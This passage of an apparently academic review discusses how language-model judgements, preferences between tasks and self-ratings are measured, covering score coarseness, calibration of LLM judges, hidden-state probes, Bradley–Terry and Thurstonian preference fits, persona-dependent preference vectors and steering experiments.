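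In a second experiment, Gao and colleagues used the same 1,400 items throughout and divided their continuous toxicity or similarity scores into 2 to 14 levels. They kept the levels about equally common and randomised the order of the options. As the number of levels grew, the models used a smaller share of them. In one 14-level toxicity task, JEV 1.13 gave the lowest level to 66 per cent of the texts, though each level was correct for about 7 per cent.

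More levels also make a task harder, so the researchers varied the spacing between the options while keeping their number fixed. Wider spacing could improve accuracy without making the models use more of the scale, which suggests that difficulty in separating neighbouring levels does not fully explain why the models use only part of it.

Even when the models' decisions fell on only a few levels, their average probabilities remained spread over many. A model's probabilities may therefore contain distinctions that are lost when it has to choose one label. This is only a possibility, because a model that gave every text the same broad set of probabilities would produce the same average.

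### Right order, wrong place on the scale

A judge can also rank texts well and still put them in the wrong part of the scale. Suppose a worker rates five summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 out of 9, where 7 means good enough to use without edits. A judge that rates them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 has the order exactly right, but it finds none of them usable and the worker finds three. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, use this example to separate order from placement. Any change of the form

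new score = a × old score + b, with a above zero

preserves the order of the texts, whatever it does to the number that reach 7.

Lyu and Thompson compared 33 judge set-ups, built on six families of models, with 4,501 ratings from an existing survey. In the survey, workers rated AI-written responses to tasks from occupations they reported having experience in. The comparison used pair accuracy, which measures how well a judge reproduces the workers' order. For each pair of responses to the same task that the workers rated differently, a judge scores 1 for the same order, 0 for the reverse and ½ for a tie. Guessing scores 0.5 on average.

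| Rater | Pair accuracy | Average difference from workers | Share rated 7 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | – | 0 | 61.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.595 | −3.23 | 3.0% |
| Fine-tuned judge, pointwise | 0.596 | +1.21 | about 90% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.507 | +0.91 | 97.9% |
| Word-frequency regression | 0.643 | −0.05 | 43.5% |

Claude Opus 4.7 and the fine-tuned judge ordered responses equally well, but their average scores were 4.4 points apart. Llama-3.3-70B gave nearly every response the same score, so it ordered only 5 per cent of the pairs. A model with an accurate average can still give an inaccurate share of acceptable responses. GPT-OSS-120B's average was only 0.12 above the workers', but its scores were bunched near 7, so it accepted 78 per cent of the responses.

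Researchers can correct a judge's average if they have some human ratings. The corrected scores still explained at most 8.5 per cent of the variation in individual workers' ratings. Each response had only one rating, so it is unclear how much of the remaining variation comes from the judges' errors and how much from differences between workers.

#### A baseline that counts words

The regression in the last row of the table is a text-only baseline that takes the response as input but not the task. Its pair accuracy of 0.643 is above the median judge's 0.631 and close to the best judge's 0.658.

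Lyu and Thompson trained the regression on 36,649 of the workers' ratings, which gave it an advantage over most of the judges, because they had only instructions, or instructions and a few examples. The best judge was also fine-tuned, so comparing it with the regression is more informative, and its lead was only 0.015.

The judges may still use more than vocabulary, because noise in the workers' ratings limits how high any score can go. The regression may also have learned to recognise which AI system wrote a response, since the same systems produced the training and test responses.

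#### Scores that depend on the list

Lyu and Thompson found that changing the scoring format can improve how a model orders individual responses but worsen how it orders tasks and occupations. They switched a single fine-tuned model from scoring responses one at a time to scoring the responses to a task together, after some worked examples. The correlation with workers' ratings rose from 0.214 to 0.263 for individual responses, but fell from 0.215 to 0.096 for task averages and from 0.254 to 0.087 for occupation averages. All three changes recurred in separate data, under criteria the researchers had fixed in advance.

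The likely reason is that the scores in a list behave like ranks. Differences between sets of responses accounted for only 18 per cent of the variation in scores when the model scored responses in a list, compared with 38 per cent when it scored each response alone. If a model gives the best response in every list an 8, its scores do not reflect that some lists are better than others. Such a score describes a response's rank within its list, which the model can work out only after reading the other responses. The experiment cannot isolate the effect of the list format, because the examples and questions in the prompt also changed.

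### Ratings from probabilities and hidden states

If a judge's stated scores are coarse, its probabilities or hidden states may allow finer distinctions. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, first measured how coarse and unstable stated scores are. They had 12 judges separately rate two responses to each of 5,000 prompts, and sampled ten ratings per response. Even the most consistent judges gave a response its most common rating only 70 to 80 per cent of the time.

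On a scale of 1 to 5, a Llama model with 70 billion weights scored GPT-4's preferred response higher than the other in 50.1 per cent of pairs, lower in 7.4 per cent and the same in 42.5 per cent. On a scale of 1 to 10, ties fell to 27.1 per cent, while correct orders rose to 61.2 per cent and wrong orders to 11.7 per cent.

Girrbach and colleagues then tried three other ways to obtain a rating:

- They averaged the possible scores, weighting each by its probability.
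- They asked whether the response was good and used the probability of "yes".
- They trained a probe on the hidden state at the point where the model would state its rating.

The weighted average can separate responses that receive the same stated score. Suppose a model gives one response a 7, 8 or 9 with probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and another the same scores with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The most likely score is 8 for both, but the averages are 8.2 and 7.8.

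When the judges compared two responses, the weighted average and the probability of "yes" generally matched or beat stated scores, with average accuracy up to 5 percentage points higher. The probe helped most in models whose output probabilities were unreliable. For predicting individual human or GPT-4 ratings, the probability of "yes" did worse than the other two output-based scores because it was usually close to 0 or 1.

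#### Probes for pairwise judgements

Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, read comparisons from hidden states. Their method has four steps:

- The prompt presents two texts and asks, for example, which is more coherent.
- The researchers add a statement that the answer is Choice 1, and in a second copy that it is Choice 2. They save the hidden state at the final "1" or "2".
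- From each hidden state they subtract the average for that ending, which removes the general difference between the tokens "1" and "2".
- They subtract the second result from the first. What remains should reflect which statement fits the model's judgement.

A supervised probe learns from human choices how to classify these differences. An unsupervised probe uses the direction in which the differences vary most and, like contrast-consistent ranking, does not show which end of the scale is higher.

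The researchers tested models from four families on judgements of text quality and common-sense reasoning. The unsupervised probes agreed with the human labels better than prompting did for every model except the smallest, which had 0.5 billion weights. The researchers averaged the prompted answers over both orders of the texts, so a simple preference for one position cannot explain the difference. In the Gemma 2 family, supervised probes also beat models fine-tuned on the same number of examples, so the amount of training data cannot explain their lead.

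Maiya and colleagues describe their probes as reading the model's latent knowledge. But both they and Girrbach and colleagues probe the model only after asking it for a judgement. Their studies show that hidden states can contain more about a judgement than the stated answer does, but they can't show that a model represents the quality of a text when it only has to translate or continue it.

### Emphasis in sentences that the model only reads

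*Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* includes probe readings taken without asking the model for a rating. The researchers passed sentences from audiobooks through Qwen3.8 27B and probed for the level of emphasis on each word. Software had assigned the levels from the pitch, loudness and timing of the recordings.

Much of this can be predicted from the word alone, since speakers stress "river" more often than "the". The researchers therefore trained the same probe on the embedding layer, which contains no information about context.

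| Method | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| Each word's most common label | 62.0% |
| Probe on the embedding layer | 62.9% |
| Probe on the best layer | 66.7% |
| The model's answers, no examples | 58.6% |
| The model's answers, 500 examples | 62.0% |

The two probes had the same training data, so the gain of 3.8 points comes from context that the model had added to its hidden states. The model added this context without being asked about emphasis, which is evidence of default encoding.

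The model may not have encoded emphasis as such. A more flexible classifier scored 66.6 per cent when it received each sentence as a series of random codes, one for each word, with no language model involved. A classifier can therefore match the probe's score using only information about neighbouring words and their order. The researchers claim only that a linear classifier can recover the labels, not that the model has a concept of emphasis.

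Changing the task framing did little to improve the answers. Adjusting the model's probabilities to fit the labels raised accuracy only to 62.3 per cent. In a smaller test, asking which of two words was more emphasised, for every pair in a sentence, gave 59.9 per cent, compared with 60.9 per cent for the original question scored in the same way. The answers reflected some context, but the model put the strongest emphasis on the last word in 45.5 per cent of sentences, compared with 31.9 per cent in the recordings. It seems to have relied partly on a rule of thumb about where stress falls.

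### Prompts that change what hidden states encode

Experiments with images compare default and prompted encoding more directly. In *On the rankability of visual embeddings* (2025), Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh studied image encoders, which turn a picture into a list of numbers. They looked for a rank axis, a direction along which the pictures fall in order of some attribute, such as a person's age or the size of a crowd. Many encoders had one, and two extreme examples were often enough to find it.

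The order is therefore present even when the model is not asked about it, but the axis may not be a dedicated representation. The age axes found in two collections of faces had a cosine similarity of only 0.36, so each axis probably includes features specific to its collection. Finding an axis from a written description alone also worked less well than training one on labelled pictures.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Ordinal Evidence, Misaligned Outputs*, varied the prompt for models that accept both pictures and text. They trained probes on the last token of either a neutral prompt or one that named the scale and the form of the answer. The effect of the second prompt depended on the property:

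- For grades of diabetic eye disease, the rank correlation rose from between 0.255 and 0.365 to about 0.76.
- For the period of old colour photographs, it rose from between 0.551 and 0.586 to between 0.773 and 0.843.
- For people's ages and the beauty of pictures, it was already high with the neutral prompt, so there was less room to improve.

Age and beauty thus appear to be available by default, while the models seem to work out much of the grade of disease, or at least bring it to the last token, only when prompted for it. The gain might instead come from any detailed instruction, so testing a prompt about an unrelated scale would help to confirm this interpretation.

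The models' stated answers were 16 to 77 percentage points less accurate than the probes, which had the benefit of labelled training data. Li and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the output step, because only about 1 per cent of the probe's direction, measured by squared length, lies in the space that separates one digit from another in the output. A random direction in a space of several thousand dimensions would typically score even lower, at 0.1 to 0.3 per cent, and later layers can still transform what a probe reads at an earlier one, so the 1 per cent figure is weaker evidence for this explanation than it seems.

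*Zero-Shot Rankability* (2026) uses the influence of the prompt to rank pictures without labelled examples. In models that process pictures and text together, an axis found from text prompts alone performed 90 per cent as well as a trained axis, compared with 61 per cent in older models that encode pictures and text separately. The researchers attribute the gap to two differences. The newer models represent pictures and text more similarly, and their representation of a picture changes with the prompt, so age is easier to read from the representation when the prompt mentions age. The 90 per cent figure therefore describes what these models encode once a prompt has named the attribute. To learn what they encode by default, a researcher would have to leave that prompt out.

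## Choosing between tasks

When a model chooses between writing a poem and solving an equation, there is no correct answer, so researchers have only its choices and hidden states as evidence. They want to know whether the choices reveal an order the model already represents or one it produces because it is prompted to choose.

Psychologists have long asked the same question about people. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) cites the psychologist Paul Slovic, who argued in 1995 that people often have no complete ranking of their options and construct a preference when asked, using whichever considerations seem relevant at that moment.

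Part of the evidence is the preference reversal, which Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reported in 1971. In a typical case, one bet offers a high chance of a small prize and another offers a small chance of a large prize. Many people choose the first bet but put a higher price on the second. If people read off one stored value for each bet, choosing and pricing should rank the bets in the same order. A reversal does not rule out stored values, because people might make the error when they turn a value into a price.

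### Constructed preferences, non-attitudes and effects of wording

Ghafouri and colleagues apply this research to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers use people's ratings of answers to train a model. They argue that an inconsistent rating can have several causes:

- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.
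- A constructed preference rests on real considerations, but their weight depends on the moment. One person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and later 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.
- A systematic effect of wording or order moves the answer in a predictable direction for reasons unrelated to the content.

These causes affect what a researcher can learn from the answers. Someone who chooses A over B in 75 per cent of contexts has a weak but measurable preference. Someone with a non-attitude has no preference to measure, and an effect of wording can be mistaken for a strong preference.

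The causes of inconsistent ratings are hard to tell apart in practice. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which one person rated identical exchanges at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement failures (such as careless reading) and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. They separated the first two groups mainly by content, since generic content such as a greeting gives people little to have a preference about. Their finding that all the inconsistent ratings of generic content were non-attitudes therefore follows largely from how they defined non-attitudes.

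They also found a person who rated two nearly equivalent requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and 0 for harmfulness. They count this as a constructed preference, but it could equally be an effect of wording.

Some of these tests work less well on models. Repeating a prompt is a weak test if the model always outputs its most probable answer, because it will respond in nearly the same way every time, whether or not it has a preference. Rewording the question and reversing the options are more informative.

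### Fitting scores to pairwise choices

To turn many choices into a ranking, researchers look for one score per task that predicts the choices. A standard method is the Bradley–Terry model, which has the same form as the Rasch model for exam results:

chance of choosing task i over task j = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_i − s_j))

Here s_i and s_j are the scores of the two tasks. If the scores are equal, each task has a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A task that leads by 1 has a 73 per cent chance, and one that leads by 2 has an 88 per cent chance. Only the difference between scores affects these probabilities, so researchers can set one score to zero. They then fit the other scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible.

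Suppose that two models each make 100 choices between every pair of three tasks: writing a poem, solving an equation and drafting a letter.

| Pair | First model's choices | Prediction | Second model's choices | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem over equation | 73 | 73 | 73 | 50 |
| Equation over letter | 73 | 73 | 73 | 50 |
| Poem over letter | 88 | 88 | 27 | 50 |

The first model's choices fit scores of 2 for the poem, 1 for the equation and 0 for the letter. The second model usually chooses the poem over the equation, the equation over the letter, and the letter over the poem. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, and the method's best fit gives all three tasks the same score.

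A good fit therefore shows that a model's choices are coherent, but not that the model stores a score for each task. If a model always chose the task with the shorter description, its choices would never be circular, and scores would fit them very well even though the model had compared only lengths. Scores would fit just as well if a model evaluated each task only when a prompt asked it to choose.

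The fitted scores can also hide how a model chooses. If it always picks the first option, averaging over both orders gives every task a 50 per cent chance of being chosen, the same result as if the model were indifferent.

### Do larger models have coherent values?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, make the case that coherent values emerge as models grow. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. They fitted a Thurstonian model, which resembles Bradley–Terry but gives each outcome an average score μ and a spread σ:

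chance of choosing x over y = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

The fitted scores predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. Circular choices became rarer with size, and in the largest models they occurred in fewer than 1 per cent of sets of three outcomes. If a model picked the winner of each pair at random, a quarter of these sets would be circular, because two of the eight possible patterns are circular. But a model that followed a single surface feature would make no circular choices, so this result does not show what the choices are based on.

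Other tests went beyond the original pairs. The score for a gamble was closer to the probability-weighted average score of its possible results in larger models than in smaller ones. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted score more than 60 per cent of the time. These results are better evidence of values that extend across situations, though a model could still work out those values on demand.

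Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the scores from the hidden states for individual outcomes. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted scores did. This suggests the hidden states contain information relevant to the choice. The result does not show how well a classifier could predict the choices from the text alone, and many of the descriptions make it obvious whether the outcome is good or bad.

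#### Making an outcome better or worse

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object that researchers can easily fit scores to a fixed set of choices. They argue that coherent values should also extend to new cases. If a model prefers A to B, it should still prefer A when A becomes better.

They took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had a language model write three worse and three better versions of each, making seven-step ladders. Each of 16 model configurations then compared every step with 30 other outcomes, 20 times per pair. A coherent model should choose each step at least as often as the step below it.

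When the models compared two steps of the same ladder, they chose the better one 97.3 per cent of the time on average. But when they compared every step of a ladder with another outcome, their rate of choosing the ladder rose or stayed the same from each step to the next in only 59.5 per cent of cases. This figure ranged from 10.1 per cent for a base model to 80.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning.

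Coherence did not rise steadily with size. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 Nano scored 25.3 per cent, Mini 54.1 per cent and the full model 41.3 per cent. Reasoning raised these scores to 58.2, 74.3 and 58.6 per cent respectively, but lowered GLM-4.5's score from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent.

A single small dip counts as a failure, even if the model's choices mostly follow the ladder. On average, the closest curve without dips accounted for 93 per cent of the variation. But a model also passes if it chooses the ladder's outcome equally often at every step, because a flat curve has no dips. Opus 4.6 had notably flat curves, and fewer of them showed a reliable trend than in any other model. GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning responded to the steps much more often but had many more dips. A model can therefore score well partly because it doesn't respond to the changes.

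These results conflict less with *Utility Engineering* than they seem to. A ladder has 21 pairs of steps, and it fails if even one pair is reversed. If each pair had an independent 1 per cent chance of a reversal, 19 per cent of ladders would fail. Neighbouring steps are also deliberately similar, whereas outcomes drawn at random are often far apart. Both sets of results fit a model whose choices follow a broad order but are unreliable when the options are close. However, Ajayi and colleagues show that the broad order is a poor guide to some choices, especially those about religion and personal freedom.

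#### General principles and particular choices

Models may also state a general principle and then choose against it. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, call the principle a stated preference and the choice a revealed one. They wrote 23 general questions and paired each with several specific situations, then measured how far the probability of following a principle changed:

deviation = |chance in the specific situations − chance in the general question|

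The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of this deviation may not reflect preference reversal, because some of the general and specific questions are about different things. One general question is whether people value looks over money when they choose a partner. In the specific version, the model plays Peter and chooses which of two women he likes. A model could consistently answer that most people value looks and still choose differently for Peter.

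Another general question is whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. In one specific version, a car can avoid five pedestrians only by hitting two other people. A model could reasonably answer the two questions differently, because the specific version sacrifices two people rather than one. Gu and colleagues' results are good evidence that a model's general statements do not reliably predict its choices, but weaker evidence that the model has no stable preference.

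### Why a pairwise linear probe cannot settle the question

Choices alone cannot show whether a model stores a value for each option. One way to look for such values is to take the hidden states for two options, subtract one from the other, and train a linear probe to predict the preferred option from the difference. With weights w and no constant term, the probe's result is:

w · (h_A − h_B) = w · h_A − w · h_B

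The right-hand side is a score for A minus a score for B. The probe therefore ranks items by individual scores, even though the researcher trained it on pairs, so it cannot reproduce the circle of poem, equation and letter. Its success cannot show whether a preference belongs to each item or exists only in the comparison, because the probe has the same form in both cases.

Kirin (2026) makes this point in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, correcting the study's earlier conclusion. The study used Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a looped transformer that runs the same layers four times for each token. Its data were pairs of replies from which a person had chosen one, so the probes predicted human preferences rather than the model's.

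The first version reported 84.5 per cent accuracy for a probe trained on pairs and 21.75 per cent for one trained on single replies. It concluded that the model represents preference as a comparison. Both figures came from a mistake in splitting the data into training and test sets. The first probe's test set contained training pairs in reverse order. For 74 per cent of the second probe's test replies, the other reply in the pair was in the training set. It came from the same conversation but had the opposite label, so the probe tended to give the wrong answer.

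With each pair kept on one side of the division, the probes ranked 61.5 and 60.8 per cent of pairs correctly, a difference that could be due to chance. Kirin then compared two non-linear networks, which can differ in the way that linear probes cannot. The network that scored each reply separately ranked 64.9 per cent of pairs correctly, and the one that read both together ranked 65.6 per cent correctly. The uncertainty interval for the difference ran from 0.0 to 1.4 percentage points, so the question remains open.

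The same limit does not apply directly to the probes that Maiya and colleagues use to judge texts. These probes use the difference between the hidden states from two prompts. Each prompt contains both texts, so each hidden state may already reflect a comparison.

### A preference direction from single tasks

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, trained their probes on prompts that contain only one task. They used two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, and 6,000 tasks, including ordinary requests from users, mathematics problems and harmful requests. Their method has three steps:

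- They show the model two tasks and tell it to choose one and complete it. From many such choices, they fit a Thurstonian score for each task.
- They give the model each task by itself, with no choice, and save the hidden state at the end of the prompt.
- They train a linear probe to predict the task's score from that hidden state.

They call the probe's direction the preference vector. On new tasks, its readings correlated with the fitted scores at 0.867 in Gemma and 0.943 in Qwen.

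The information is therefore available before the model has anything to compare. This is evidence that the model stores a representation of something that predicts its choices. But a prompt with a single task still tells the model to do that task, so the model might not evaluate a task that a text only quotes, as with difficulty.

#### Topic and descriptive content

The probe might only detect a task's topic, such as mathematics, which Gemma often chooses, or harmful requests, which it usually avoids. To test this, Gilg and colleagues left out one of 14 topics at a time, trained the probe on the others and tested it on the missing topic. The correlation fell slightly in Gemma, to 0.834, and somewhat more in Qwen, to 0.872.

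They also trained a probe on the output of a text encoder, a separate model that turns a text into a list of numbers. The probes on Gemma and Qwen predicted the scores better, especially on new topics. An earlier forum report on the same project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, used a smaller text encoder. On new topics, the probe on that encoder reached a correlation of 0.35, compared with 0.82 for the probe on Gemma. A probe on Gemma's base version, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, reached 0.63. Much of the useful information therefore does not depend on that training.

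These controls make it unlikely that the probe detects only the topic, but it could still be detecting descriptive features that many topics share, such as how harmful or how clear a request is. The direction also separated true statements from false ones when the model was prompted to say them, so it may track something broader than preferences between tasks, such as how readily the model would produce a text.

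#### Changing the preference and keeping the task

If a probe measures preference, its reading should change when the model's choices change, even if the task stays the same. Gilg and colleagues added instructions such as "you adore cheese" to the prompt. For tasks about the named subject, the change in the probe's reading correlated at about 0.95 with the change in how often the model chose the task. The correlation was still 0.86 when the subject and the type of task favoured opposite choices, as in a mathematics problem about cheese for a model told it hates cheese.

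They then gave the models ten-sentence biographies that differed only in one sentence about an interest. In 36 of 40 cases in Gemma and 26 of 28 in Qwen, changing that sentence from a dislike to a liking raised the probe's reading for the matching task more than for any of 49 other tasks. This is evidence that the probe doesn't give each task a fixed reading. However, the prompt states the preference, so a probe could succeed by detecting a match between the stated interest and the task.

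A harder test uses a persona, a character that a prompt tells the model to play. The researchers chose a man who enjoys cruelty. They paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics, added a response that carried out each request, and read the direction at the end of the response. In Gemma, harmful requests scored 4.52 lower than harmless ones without a persona and 1.15 higher with the evil persona. A probe on the text encoder still scored harmful requests lower in both cases, by 3.23 without a persona and 1.01 with the evil one.

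The reversal is the best evidence that the direction reflects more than a description of the text, but it appeared in only one setting. In Qwen, and in Gemma when the researchers read the direction at the end of the request, the gap shrank but did not reverse.

#### Sharing between personas

If personas share a representation of preference, a probe trained without a persona should predict their choices too. But some personas choose much as the model does by default, which could by itself make the probe accurate. Gilg and colleagues therefore compared the probe's accuracy with the correlation between each persona's preferences and the model's default ones. The probe beat this baseline for all six personas.

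The evil persona's preferences correlated at −0.146 with the model's default preferences, while the probe's readings correlated at +0.243 with the persona's preferences. The change of sign suggests some sharing, but the readings explain only about 6 per cent of the variation in the persona's preferences. A similar test in the forum report, with what appears to be the same character, gave a correlation of −0.16. The two tests used different tokens and layers, so the result for this persona may depend on such choices.

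The sharing was also uneven when personas came from fine-tuning rather than a prompt. Probes transferred to 11 characters fine-tuned into an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but hardly at all between the default Qwen model and a version fine-tuned to be sadistic (correlations of −0.10 and +0.05).

### How strong is the causal evidence?

To test whether the direction affects choices, Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma while it chose between two tasks. They added the direction to the hidden states at one task's tokens and subtracted it at the other's. In layer 23, this moved the chance of choosing the first of these tasks from about 1 per cent at the strongest negative setting to about 99 per cent at the strongest positive one. Random directions of the same size had no effect. Steering also worked under all six personas and could make the evil persona choose a helpful task.

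The forum report made a much weaker claim. Its steering changed the model's chance of choosing a task by about 17 percentage points, and only on pairs where the model was already undecided. The report described its own causal evidence as weak.

| Experiment | Pairs of tasks | Steering strength (share of the hidden state's typical size) | Effect on choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum report, Gemma | 300 undecided pairs | 3% | About 17 points |
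| Later paper, Gemma | 150 pairs, balanced for harm | 6% | From about 1% to 99% |
| Later paper, Qwen | 10 pairs | 5% | At most 6 points |

The figures for Gemma are not fully comparable, because the 17 points seem to be a change from the unsteered model, while the later figures run from one extreme to the other. But the difference is too large for this to explain. The choice of layer is a more likely reason. The forum report took its direction from layer 31, where the probe worked best, while the later paper searched the layers and found that steering worked mainly between layers 17 and 26. Changing a value therefore has the most effect at different layers from those where it is easiest to read.

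The researchers chose the final range of steering strengths after seeing results, and some tasks appeared both in the pairs used to choose the layer and in the final test. These choices may have inflated the effect somewhat, but they could hardly produce a swing of 98 points.

In Qwen, the same method had almost no effect, even though Qwen's probe was more accurate than Gemma's. The causal claim therefore applies only to Gemma for now. Steering strengths of up to 200 per cent of the hidden state's typical size did not help. However, this was a pilot with only ten pairs, and Qwen sends each token through only some of its components, which may make steering less effective.

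#### Influence without necessity

Even in Gemma, steering does not show that the model normally relies on this direction. When Gilg and colleagues removed the direction from the hidden states at a layer, 98 to 99 per cent of the model's choices stayed the same. Removing a random direction changed more of them. The researchers suggest that the choice is spread over many directions, so removing this one has little effect. They claim to have found a direction that predicts and steers choices, but not that it is the only one.

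Steering might also work by making one task more prominent, as in the example of Oslo and Madrid. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that they have not ruled out every such explanation. Asking the steered model which task it would rather skip would help test whether prominence explains the effect.

The direction partly meets the standard for a dedicated representation, because its readings change with Gemma's preferences and it can alter Gemma's choices. The removal experiment does not settle whether Gemma uses the direction in ordinary choices.

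#### From two tasks to one choice

Patching gives some information about when the model settles on a task. Gilg and colleagues showed Gemma the same two tasks in both orders and copied the hidden state at the end of one prompt into the other. Copying all layers switched the model's choice in 56.9 per cent of cases. Copying a single layer switched it more than half the time between layers 28 and 34, but hardly ever before layer 25 or from layer 35 onwards.

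Suppose the model chooses the poem over the letter in either order, and a state is copied from a prompt with the poem second into a prompt with the letter second. If the model now chooses the letter because it is second, the state must contain the winning position. This resembles the result for written numbers, where patching changed the winning position without changing the number written there.

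In a smaller test, the patch changed the model's choice in about 84 per cent of cases when the tasks stayed the same, and in about 31 per cent when the researchers replaced both tasks with unrelated ones. They infer that the hidden state records both the position and the identity of the chosen task. The evidence for identity is less clear, because a state that recorded only "the poem" would not have changed the model's choice of the poem.

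The layers where steering works come before those where patching changes the choice. This is consistent with Gemma evaluating the tasks first and then working out which one to choose, but the experiments do not show how the first step leads to the second.

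## Models rating their own states

Researchers can check a model's stated preference between two tasks against the tasks it chooses, but they have no such choice to check when a model rates its own happiness at 7 out of 9. The main independent evidence about such a rating is in the model's hidden states. Martorell and Bianchi used these to test whether such ratings describe a state that exists before the model is asked.

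### The design of *Don't Ask*

The researchers tested eight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with between 1 billion and 27 billion weights. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played the user. Sixty of the topics were everyday ones, such as baking sourdough. The researchers wrote the other 40 to bring out a particular state, such as one where the user's job application had failed again.

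The study covers four states: wellbeing (happy or sad), interest (interested or bored), focus (focused or distracted) and impulsivity (impulsive or planning). To build a wellbeing probe, the researchers had a model answer neutral questions, such as what photosynthesis is, once under instructions to be happy and once under instructions to be sad. The probe's direction is the difference between the two average hidden states, as in Noël's study, but scaled down where hidden states vary a lot. A higher reading means "happier".

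After each reply, the researchers copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the model to rate how happy it was "right now" from 0 to 9, answering with only the number. The original conversation continued without the question, so earlier ratings could not affect later ones.

They calculated each rating as the average of the ten digits, weighted by their probabilities, as Girrbach and colleagues did for ratings of texts. The most probable digit would have been a poor measure because it hardly varied. Across the four states, it varied about as much as if a model had used only 1.4 to 2.1 digits equally often.

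#### Four places to read the probe

Suppose a user writes that a loaf came out flat, and the model replies that the oven was probably too cool. In the original conversation, the user then asks how to check the temperature, and the model explains. In a copy of the conversation, the rating question replaces the user's second message, and the model answers "6".

| Reading | Where it comes from | In the example |
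|---|---|---|
| Start | The token that opens the model's reply | Just before the reply about the oven |
| Prior | The average over the whole reply | The reply about the oven |
| Next | The token that opens the following reply in the original conversation | Just before the explanation about temperature |
| Post | The token that opens the answer to the rating question | Just before "6" |

Prior measures the state the rating is supposed to describe. Next and Post follow the same history and come from the same kind of token, so they differ only in the message just before them.

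### What the ratings follow

The table shows how many standard deviations the rating changes when the probe's reading rises by one standard deviation. The figures are averaged over the eight models and adjusted for the general drift of ratings during a conversation.

| State | Start | Prior | Next | Post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| Interest | 0.04 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.27 |
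| Focus | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Impulsivity | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

Across the 32 combinations of eight models and four states, the association with Prior was positive and statistically significant in 13, where the probe explained an average of 2.0 per cent of the variation in ratings. The association with Post was significant in 19, where the probe explained 13.6 per cent. Both figures are inflated because they include only the significant cases. Over all 32 combinations, they fall to 1.0 and 8.4 per cent, so most of the variation in ratings remains unexplained even at the token that produces them.

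The models' ratings and the probe readings also moved in opposite directions during a conversation. Between the first turn and the tenth, the average ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus rose by 0.46 to 0.86 points, while the Prior readings for the same states fell by 0.33 to 0.63 standard deviations.

The wording could explain part of the mismatch, since the question is about "right now" and Prior covers the previous reply. So the researchers also asked how happy the model had felt while writing that reply. This raised the association with Prior by at most 0.05, and the association never exceeded 0.11.

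### How far the question moves the state

Martorell and Bianchi compared Post with Next to measure the effect of the question itself. The readings differed by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A neutral question about the length of the previous reply shifted the readings just as much, so the shift is not specific to questions about feelings.

The model also had to answer both questions with only a single digit. The hidden state just before a one-digit answer may differ from the one before a paragraph because of the format alone. Having the model answer a question about mood in a sentence would help separate the effect of format from that of mood.

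For an ordinal judgement, the size of the shift matters less than whether it preserves the order. If the question lowered every reading by 3.1 standard deviations, the conversations would still rank the same by wellbeing. The correlations suggest that most of the order was lost. The median correlation between Start and Next, which come from consecutive replies, was 0.50. Between Post and Next, it was 0.12 after the question about the model's state and 0.15 after the question about length.

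The earlier conversation still had some influence after the question was asked. The correlation between the rating and Post rose from 0.14 in the first turn to 0.30 in the last four, which would be surprising if the earlier conversation had none.

The direction of the shift also depended on the model. The question lowered the focus reading by 4.8 standard deviations in Llama 3B and raised it by 3.8 in Gemma 27B. So if two models' readings differ after the question, the difference may come from how they respond to it.

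### Objections to the interpretation

#### The probe may be reading the rating

Post comes from the same hidden state that determines which digit the model outputs. A probe there might detect the coming digit rather than happiness, which would produce a strong association even if the model had no state of happiness.

Start and Next are also single tokens but are only weakly associated with the rating, so reading one token instead of a whole reply does not explain the result. Readings taken after the question about length also barely predict the happiness rating (0.01 to 0.07 across the four states), so the association depends on the question that produced the rating.

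Neither control separates happiness from the digit that expresses it, as Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge. Reversing the scale, so that 0 means happiest, would be a good test. Higher probe readings should then go with lower digits if the probe detects happiness, and with higher digits if it detects the digit itself.

Steering gives some causal evidence. The researchers added each probe's direction to the hidden states throughout the conversation, the question and the answer. The rating moved in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations. Steering towards one end of the scale rather than the other changed the rating by 0.9 to 2.1 points on average. In two combinations the rating moved the wrong way, and one of these, impulsivity in Gemma 1B, moved by 4.6 points.

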